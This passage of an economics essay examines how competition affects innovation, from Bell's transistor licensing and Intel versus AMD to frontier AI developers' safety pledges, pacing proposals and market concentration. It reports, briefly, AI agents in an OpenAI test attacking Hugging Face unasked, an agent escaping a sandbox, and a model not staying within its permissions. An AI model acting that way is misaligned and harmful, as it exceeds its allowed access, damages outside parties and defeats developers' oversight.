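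Bell itself kept inventing. It cited its own old patents a little less, but this offset less than a third of the increase in citations by other companies. The staff of Bell Laboratories grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. This is only weak evidence against Schumpeter's claim that inventors need protection from imitators, because the decree still let Bell charge reasonable royalties on later patents. Bell lost the reward for past inventions but kept most of the reward for new ones. Bell was also regulated, and an unregulated company would have had more to lose.

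In 1984 the government went further and broke up the Bell System. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found that telecommunications patenting rose by 19 per cent because of companies unrelated to Bell, while Bell's successor companies took out fewer patents but produced no fewer top inventions. The breakup thus had a clearer effect on telecommunications patenting than free licences alone.

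### How the transistor spread

Bell started licensing the transistor four years before the decree. In April 1952, more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how to make transistors. Over 30 companies then bought licences for $25,000 each, which counted towards later royalties. Bell's managers probably licensed the transistor to avoid drawing attention to their market power during the lawsuit, though some of its engineers also hoped to learn from other firms' improvements. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, first learned about transistors on Bell's course. Sony, then a struggling young company, bought a licence in 1953 and later sold more than 1.5 million pocket radios.

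*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that patents building on the transistor jumped after 1952, especially in other fields of technology. Inventors who had attended the course increased their patenting most relative to their usual rate, but those who had not attended accounted for most of the total increase. Patenting did not jump again when licences became free in 1956, so permission and practical knowledge seem to have mattered more than price.

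Watzinger and colleagues estimate that citations to Bell's transistor-related patents rose by 52 per cent, about four times the increase for its other patents. They warn against taking this figure at face value, because the transistor was so exceptional that citations to its patents might have risen faster than those to any comparison group anyway. They also think that Bell would probably have licensed it less generously without the lawsuit. If they are right, the government's attempt to end Bell's monopoly helped to spread a technology that the monopoly had invented.

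### Competing with chips already sold

Intel and its smaller rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) sold about 95 per cent of the processors in personal computers. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated how quickly processors would have improved if Intel had been the only producer. They could measure innovation directly because standard tests measure each processor's speed.

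Goettler and Gordon built a model of the processor industry in which each firm sets a price and a research budget every three months. Consumers decide whether to buy a new processor or keep the old one, knowing that better ones will come. Goettler and Gordon then looked for the consumer tastes and research abilities that made the model match the real industry from 1993 to 2004, including its prices, market shares and rate of improvement. They then ran the simulation again without AMD.

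Without AMD, processors would have improved 4.2 per cent faster, but prices would have been 50 per cent higher, and buyers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year even after counting the benefit of faster chips. Processor performance was doubling about every seven quarters, and a rate 4.2 per cent higher would shorten that time by less than a month.

Intel improves its processors even as a monopolist because the old ones do not wear out. In 2004, 82 per cent of computer purchases replaced an earlier machine. Suppose a customer's present processor is worth 100 to her and Intel offers one worth 130. She will pay at most 30 for it, and nothing for another copy of the one she has. A monopolist whose product lasts competes with everything it has already sold, so it would soon run out of customers if it stopped improving the product.

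Now suppose AMD offers a processor worth 120 for a price of 10. Buying it would leave the customer 10 better off, so Intel can charge her no more than 20 for its new one. AMD's offer cuts Intel's reward for the improvement by a third, which is the Schumpeterian effect. There is no replacement effect, because Intel could make no further profit from her with the old processor.

Goettler and Gordon found that this result reverses under several conditions. If enough people are buying their first computer, Intel innovates more slowly alone than with a rival, because it can sell to them without improving its chips. Two firms also innovate faster than one when buyers care a great deal about quality and little about price. How easily a lagging firm can learn from the leader matters too, and two firms innovate faster than a monopolist only when learning is moderately easy. If the lagging firm learns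 nothing, it eventually gives up, as in the race models. If it learns very easily, the leader gains little by pulling ahead.

Intermediate amounts of competition also did best in another simulation, where Intel kept AMD out of part of the market. Intel was accused of doing this by rewarding computer makers for using only its chips, and in 2009 it paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle the claims. In the simulation, innovation was fastest when AMD could not reach half the market, and buyers were best off when it could not reach 40 per cent.

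All these figures come from a simulated market that new firms cannot enter. In reality, an Intel without AMD might have attracted a new competitor, or worried that one would appear. The argument applies less well to companies that rent out their technology. A developer that charges a monthly fee for access to an AI model does not have to persuade existing customers to replace something they own, so it could keep collecting the fee while improving the model slowly.

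### Why established disk-drive makers moved slowly

In the 1980s, makers of hard disk drives had to decide when to move from 5.25-inch drives to the new 3.5-inch generation. In a 2017 study, Mitsuru Igami modelled the industry from 1981 to 1998. Unlike Goettler and Gordon, he included newcomers, and at times the industry had more than two dozen firms.

As Griffith and Van Reenen summarise his results, the established firms had lower costs than the newcomers and good reason to move first and keep them out. They still innovated less, because the new drives would have taken sales from their old ones. This replacement effect outweighed both their cost advantage and the fear of losing their position that Gilbert and Newbery had described.

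Igami's finding seems to contradict the result for Intel, probably because the two industries were in different situations. Personal computers were spreading quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, and every new machine needed a disk drive. An established maker could therefore keep selling old drives to first-time buyers, and the new generation of drives put that income at risk. This resembles Goettler and Gordon's case with many first-time buyers, in which a monopolist also innovates more slowly.

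Igami and Uetake later studied the disk drive industry from 1996 to 2016, when mergers reduced it to three producers worldwide. They estimated how fast drives would have improved with different numbers of firms. Griffith and Van Reenen, summarizing the results, report that innovation increased with a second firm and again with a third, but that further firms made no clear difference. On this evidence, regulators are about right to resist mergers that would leave fewer than three firms.

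Similarly, when a new carmaker entered the market, the existing ones innovated less, but the industry as a whole innovated more. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude from such models that moving away from monopoly generally increases total innovation, but that the gains eventually flatten out. They consider it unclear when, if ever, more competition starts to reduce total innovation.

### The race to sequence the human genome

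The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read the complete human DNA sequence, began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would do it in three years. Later that year, the public project's leaders moved their completion date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. In 1999 they moved the draft up to 2000. Both teams announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

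The timing suggests that Celera's entry brought the complete sequence forward by about two years, but better equipment may explain part of the gain. Faster sequencing machines came on the market at about the same time, and the public laboratories bought them too, so they might have revised their timetable even without a competitor. Celera also used the data that the public project was releasing, and would have needed longer on its own. The case is therefore evidence about competition between a company and a state-funded project, not between two private companies.

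Celera charged commercial users for its data and restricted what anyone could do with them. The restrictions on a gene ended once the public project had also sequenced it, which took two years at most. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Heidi Williams (2013) compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had always been freely available. She estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent, and the effect continued after the restrictions ended. Perhaps scientists who had already started work on other genes saw little reason to switch.

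In later work with Bhaven Sampat, however, Williams found that patents on genes did not reduce follow-on research. One possible reason for the difference is that a patent holder must publish a description of the invention, whereas Celera controlled access to the information itself.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Celera's entry may have brought the sequence sooner, but its restrictions made some of it less useful. Suppose the race brought the sequence of one gene forward by two years, and the restrictions permanently cut research on that gene by 25 per cent. Four years after the earlier sequencing, scientists would have done three years' worth of research on the gene, compared with two if the sequence had come later without restrictions. After eight years the totals would be equal, at six years' worth, and from then on the later, unrestricted sequence would have led to more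 research. Most genes never came under Celera's restrictions, so for them any earlier sequencing was a pure gain.

Competition contributed little to the invention of the transistor, but outsiders developed many of its important uses once Bell gave them access to it. In the disk-drive industry, newcomers were more willing than established firms to adopt the next generation of drives. The processor study cannot test whether newcomers matter, because its model does not include any.

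How quickly a technology that could transform the economy spreads may matter as much as when it was first made to work. The first transistors were useful mainly as replacements for vacuum tubes, and the larger effects came from products that had not been practical before, such as compact computers.

A private owner can also slow that spread without a government ban. Nagler and colleagues give James Watt's steam engine, one of the central inventions of industrialisation, as the best-known example. The historian Joel Mokyr argues that Watt used his broad patent to block the development of high-pressure engines for many years. Others judge the patent less harshly, and historians still dispute how much progress it held back.

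## What AI companies have done under competition since 2022

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. "Competition" here means their race to build better models. They also compete for customers, often with the same product, so the two kinds of competition are hard to separate.

### Google's answer to ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had already built a similar system, LaMDA, but had let only a limited number of people try it. That December, Google's managers told staff that wrong answers would hurt its reputation more than a start-up's. Google still treated ChatGPT as an emergency and announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An early advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

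Google's slowness fits Arrow's replacement effect, because most of its income came from advertisements next to search results and a chatbot might replace searching. Managers' worry about Google's reputation could explain it equally well. In either case, a rival's product made Google release its own sooner. Google had already built LaMDA, so the episode is better evidence of when firms release a technology than of when they invent it.

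### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In 2023, frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures are still voluntary, so a company can usually rewrite its promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

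Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to loosen its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

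Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Promises of this kind can be defended, because a company that keeps strict rules while a careless rival takes its place loses money without making anyone much safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of matching a rival's speed also holds two firms back. But the threat works less well with many firms, because the least careful one sets the standard for the others. If a company has five rivals, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of keeping adequate safeguards in a given year, all five will do so in only about one year in three.

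The policy's condition that Anthropic have a significant lead has a similar weakness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the policy would hardly ever require Anthropic to pause.

### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that soon had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They described each company, and each country, as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the United States government to support an international effort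 to develop ways of deliberately slowing frontier AI development.

This is unusually direct testimony, from people who see the decisions being made, that competition discourages caution. But it comes from those who chose to sign, and it doesn't show how much faster the pressure makes them work.

That same month, during a test by OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic announced that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

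In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave the attack as one of two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He believed this had made progress much faster since about the summer.

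In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be very useful. If he is right, an earlier pause would have improved safety less than Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model imply, because both assume that safety improves with time alone.

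He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic immediately committed to this. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, though he noted that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

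*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, however, each side does better by racing even when it knows the other will hold back, so assurance would not change its choice. Companies that would slow down if they trusted their rivals are closer to the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where either racing or pacing can last. Independent evaluators could matter a great deal in that region.

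Martin also points to the companies' plans to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, a pressure that no agreement between them would remove. AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay his company's sale. Anthropic went ahead in November and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), raised $81.3 billion.

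Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Gan does not expect it to cause a slowdown.

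### What the companies held back

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause came after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training or testing models. OpenAI wrote that it had stopped to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported at the end of the month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

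Anthropic's main delay came later, without an accident to prompt it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, described the steps the company was taking on its own. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks. It was meant mainly to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when rivals are so close. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead.

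Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the lost time. UA.News reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers may slow Anthropic more than the new starting date does, because they leave fewer engineers working on capabilities.

Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to continue. But the post also contains some of the better evidence that the delay was real. In October, before the sale of its shares, Anthropic told investors in a legal filing that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".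 The filing deserves more weight than an essay because a false statement in it can bring legal penalties.

Meanwhile, the companies kept selling new products. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released one model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more in November, although it was holding back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable account, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. These releases do not prove that Google exploited its rivals' restraint, since it must have started training the models earlier. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little when one laboratory adopts a much slower pace, but it is too early to say whether they did.

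The causes of the pauses matter for the race models. OpenAI paused after its own agent escaped, and Anthropic delayed partly to keep thieves from taking its most valuable asset. Each company would have borne much of the loss itself, as the travel agencies do in Tsoy's model. A cautious monopolist might have done the same, and so might a firm that didn't care about the danger to outsiders. Improving alignment is a better example of caution about a shared danger, but it also improves the product.

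Still, competition did not rule out restraint. Under the policy it adopted in February, Anthropic had little obligation to stop while rivals were close behind, but it delayed anyway. Tech Trenches also cites a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. The longest of these delays lasted about four months, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei considers useful.

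### Asking for a common rule

Amodei's November essay also set out principles for a law covering frontier developers. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, tests by the government or outside auditors, and evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted it to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and let the authorities hold back models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

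The speed limit would be a waiting period, and Anthropic is already trying a version of it. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period slows development most when development is fastest. Suppose each model has to help build the next one, and a company takes 120 days to produce each generation. A 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to 180 days, so the company would build two generations a year instead of three. If automated research cut the 120 days to 10, the same wait would reduce the company's output from 36 generations a year to about five. However fast the research became, a 60-day wait would allow no more than six generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. A company could weaken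 the rule by using its older models for the research, or by calling the work safety research.

OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. They wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that developers should agree on thresholds for how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one. They complained of having to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which is the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

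OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A lower score is better, and a model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. OpenAI has published its own scores over time to help establish a shared measure. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A model could therefore become much better at long tasks with little change in its perplexity. OpenAI proposes to use other tests as well, though Constantin notes that it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

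Companies that ask for limits on themselves may want to burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this objection to Amodei's plan. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, reports his argument that large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits and assessments but businesses with many small models cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend a tenth of one per cent of it, but a company with revenue of $40 million would have to close. Amodei's proposal would answer much of this objection by limiting the rules to companies at or near the frontier, though a newcomer close to catching up would still face a barrier.

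The race models suggest another motive, to slow down without being overtaken. A company with either motive would make the same public statements. Support for rules that burden the largest companies most, such as a long waiting period for frontier models, would be better evidence of the second motive. Amodei also opposes using federal law to prevent stricter state laws, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to take either position.

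Anthropic has a theory of how competition can improve safety, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This competition for staff could work as competition for customers does in Tsoy's model, if skilled people care about safety and can judge it from outside.

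Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race for capability as well as a race for safety, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Nobody has compared the size of the two effects. Outsiders can see Anthropic's new models but little of its influence on competitors' hiring.

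Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject. In early December, however, the White House body responsible for the Accord told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, then before Congress or in draft, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would not necessarily slow research inside the companies, where recursive self-improvement happens.

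### If only one country slowed down

A common objection to an American rule is that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, analyzed this objection and estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow the Americans.

The smaller figure comes largely from the research group Epoch, which found that comparable models were released about seven months apart on average. That probably understates the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI often use new models internally for months before releasing them. The analyst would add about two months for this.

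The calculation behind the larger figure starts with computing power, of which the leading American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that this alone should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk thinks the benefit of following a leader is slightly larger than that. A developer a few months behind can also buy training material after its price has fallen, copy methods that others have already shown to work, or steal secrets.

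The effect of a slowdown depends on what American companies slow down. Suppose they kept developing at full speed but tested each model for six more months before releasing it. Chinese developers would be learning from models six months older. If learning from American models saves them about six months, they would lose roughly as much time as the Americans, and the gap between the best models on sale might hardly change. American companies' unreleased models could even pull further ahead.

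A limit on American computing power would reduce the lead more. If sixteen times as much computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies would lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their computing power, and about six and a half if they gave up three-quarters. As the gap closed, Chinese developers would also have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that this kind of slowdown would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

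There must be a limit to how long such a slowdown could last. If American companies took a year longer than planned to reach some level of capability, Chinese developers working entirely by themselves would then be about a month behind them. But Chinese developers have already learned from earlier American models, so the available margin is probably between 6 and 13 months. Amodei's extra year or two would use all of it or more, unless export controls slowed China too. He wants tighter controls on advanced chips as part of any slowdown.

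These estimates rest on little direct evidence and average over many abilities. China seems closest to the United States in programming, the ability AI systems need most to automate AI research. In February, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese developers had drawn about 16 million exchanges from its models. About 13 million of them were part of a campaign by one company, MiniMax, that focused on coding. A slowdown aimed at automated research would therefore begin where the American lead is smallest.

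American companies are trying to make copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures keep working, China will fall further behind, and the United States will be able to slow down alone with less risk to its lead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise suggests that it may be sensible to start with domestic rules before an international agreement.

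All this is a reason to doubt that if one country held back, another would simply get the technology instead. It also shows how competition for customers helps foreign rivals advance faster, since a company that releases its best model to make money lets every follower learn from it.

### Rivalry, computing power or good ideas

AI has improved quickly while companies competed, but the companies also had more computing power every year and a series of successful ideas. Bengio and colleagues attribute recent gains to new techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Larger training runs have also continued to help.

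The estimate for China can be used to divide AI progress roughly between growth in computing power and better methods. If a doubling of computing power is worth about three and a quarter months of progress, the field as a whole advances by the equivalent of one doubling every three and a quarter months. Gan assumes that actual computing power doubles only every six months. On these figures, growth in computing power would account for a little over half of the progress (3.25 ÷ 6, or 54 per cent), and better methods for the rest. The split is rough because it depends on the estimate for China and on Gan's modelling assumption, and because laboratories also need computing power to discover better methods.

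Chips would have become cheaper without rivalry, but a developer without rivals might have bought fewer of them. If a lone developer had always bought half as many, it would be a little over three months behind today's frontier, and if it had bought a quarter as many, six and a half months. The delay would be longer if rivalry also made spending grow faster. If a lone developer's computing power had doubled every year instead of every six months, after four years it would have had a sixteenth as much as the competing companies and been about 13 months behind. These estimates leave out any loss of ideas from having fewer independent teams, which Arrow would have expected to matter.

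The closeness of the race suggests that much of the progress has causes all the developers share. They read much of the same research, buy similar chips and hire from one another. When several companies reach similar abilities within a few months of one another, losing any one of them would probably delay the technology by only a few months. But the close timing could also arise because each firm works harder when a rival draws level, as the players did in the Zurich experiment.

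Recursive self-improvement makes it even harder to separate the effect of competition from other causes of progress. Amodei attributes the faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to help build its successors. A monopolist with the same models would get the same help, though it might not have used them so soon.

To measure the effect of rivalry, economists would need a comparison industry with the same science and computing power but no rivals. Watzinger and colleagues had a comparison group for Bell's patents, and Hill and Stein had one for scientists racing to publish, but frontier AI has none. Every leading developer since 2022 has faced close competitors, and China's developers differ from the American ones in their access to chips as well as in their rivals. Economists also cannot tell whether a sole developer would have delayed its next model by six weeks, by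 a year or not at all.

The closest we have to a test of competition's effect is a comparison of Google before and after ChatGPT, which covers only one firm and one event. ChatGPT gave Google a new rival, but its popularity also showed how many people wanted a chatbot, which Google could not have known before. That demand might have made Google hurry even if OpenAI had then left the market.

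## Whether rivalry keeps one AI developer from dominating

The companies building frontier AI have been closely matched since 2024, but one could still come to dominate, either by winning most of the customers or by getting far ahead in building better models. Whether rivalry keeps power divided depends on whether the gap between the companies grows.

### Why the market might tip

Economists say a market "tips" when it passes from several competing firms to one or a few that earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that many online platform markets tipped. Many firms entered and lost money for years. Most eventually gave up, and the survivors could then charge monopoly prices.

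Training a frontier AI model is very expensive, but answering one more question with it costs little, so the firm with the most customers can spread the cost of training over more of them. The computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, and spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled every year.

The number of AI companies that can survive depends on whether their combined earnings grow as fast as the cost of training a frontier model. Suppose the companies together earn $12 billion a year before paying for training, and each must spend $1 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market then has room for twelve companies. If the cost triples every year while earnings double, there is room for eight companies after one year, five after two and one after five. If earnings also triple, all twelve can stay. Korinek and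 Vipra do not claim to know which will grow faster.

A large user base helps an AI developer less than it helps a social network, because nobody gains much when a stranger joins ChatGPT. But people tend to stay with the service they know, and their conversations give its owner some extra training data, though this data advantage may be small. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that user data can even favour lagging firms if each extra batch improves a model much less than the one before.

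AI developers can gain an advantage that online platforms never had, recursive self-improvement. A company with better internal models can use them to improve its next model faster than its rivals can improve theirs. Its lead will grow unless further progress becomes much harder.

Companies can also gain power by combining stages of production, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on data from its own platforms and puts the models into its own office software. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024 and was its exclusive supplier of cloud computing, while also developing competing models. Rivals can also disappear without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid it $650 million for a licence.

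### The case against a natural monopoly

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a large technical lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the price of generating text by 92 per cent. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that competitors can stay close to the leading AI developer because each further step in a model's ability requires many times more computing power. If a full step takes ten times as much, a model half a step behind the best one needs only about a third of its computing power. Better methods then cut the cost further. Goldstein and Salib estimate that followers can match the best model about six months later for a fraction of the price. Many followers give the resulting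 model away.

They also think user data has lost much of its value. Since late 2024, developers have improved models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on hard problems in virtual environments and learns from its correct answers. Engineers build these environments, so a company does not need hundreds of millions of users to get good ones.

This is a strong argument that no company will be able to charge monopoly prices for a six-month-old model. It is weaker for the newest model, because followers learn partly from what leaders release, and leaders have started to hold models back and hide the models' reasoning. A six-month lead may also be worth far more to a company whose AI does its research than to one that only sells a chatbot.

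AI companies could still have power over their customers if prices were low. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a future in which AI companies have thin profit margins and no monopoly power but are still "immensely powerful". A government agency that runs on one company's models may depend on that company even if it pays little for them.

### When an early lead lasts

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a lead in artificial general intelligence would fade and when it would grow. Sytsma models two rival economies, one slightly ahead, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can. The leader may have better AI, use it more widely and own more of the hardware that runs it.

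Each of these leads tends to fade as the follower copies and invests, but they also feed one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. Let q be the yearly rate at which the lead in quality fades by itself and u the rate at which the lead in use fades. Let β be the strength with which use improves quality, and ρ the strength with which quality increases use. If both economies can get all the hardware they want, the leader's advantage disappears only when

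q × u > β × ρ.

If both leads fade at 20 per cent a year, the left side is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, the right side is 0.01, and the overall lead halves about every seven years on Sytsma's logarithmic scale. When they are both 0.3, the right side is 0.09, and the lead doubles about every seven years.

A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it may not protect the follower, because a richer leader can buy more hardware. Suppose the leader's advantages in quality and hardware each fade at 20 per cent a year. If its extra income adds to its hardware lead at a rate of 0.05, the lead grows only when β is above 0.6. At a rate of 0.1, the lead grows whenever β is above 0.2.

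When AI improves itself, a lead in quality grows on its own, which makes q negative. The condition then can't hold for any positive values of the other three numbers, so the lead always lasts.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs, and in half of all runs the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. The head start lasted between 3 and 24 months. A longer one made a hundredfold gap more likely but made almost no difference to whether the lead faded. When investment could respond quickly, the share of runs with such a gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month start to 62 per cent with a two-year start.

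These proportions mostly reflect the ranges chosen for the simulations. Sytsma let the growth rate of the quality lead vary between −0.30 and 0.50 a year, so AI improved itself in more than 60 per cent of the draws, and in those the lead always lasted. In the remaining draws, it faded a little more than half the time. The simulations are therefore much better evidence of what dominance depends on than of how likely it is. AI improved itself in 96 per cent of the cases that reached a hundredfold gap.

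In Sytsma's tests, self-improving AI also made a lead much harder to reverse. Once the leader was five times richer, the follower reacted by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its growth in other ways. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent with it.

A lead probably fades faster between rival companies in one country than between rival economies, because the companies hire one another's staff, buy the same chips and share many customers. At the fastest rate in Sytsma's range, a lead in quality would halve in a little over two years, while AI companies have usually overtaken one another within months. But if one company's AI began to improve itself quickly, the same reasoning would apply to its competitors.

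### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, just over three months. Between February 2024 and mid-2026 the lead changed 17 times, and half the models that held it kept it for about seven weeks or less.

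However, these figures count models, so they can include cases where a company's new model overtakes its own earlier one. The scores Epoch AI published in spring 2026 show the most recent changes in more detail.

| Release date | New leader | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
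| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

The leading model changed five times, but the leading company only three. No new leader beat the previous one by more than two points, and the range of uncertainty around each score is more than ten points wide. Some of the changes may be noise, but the companies were clearly close.

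The index also leaves out unreleased models. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company held back for about four months, does not appear in the table. If companies release less of their best work, published scores will become a worse guide to who is ahead.

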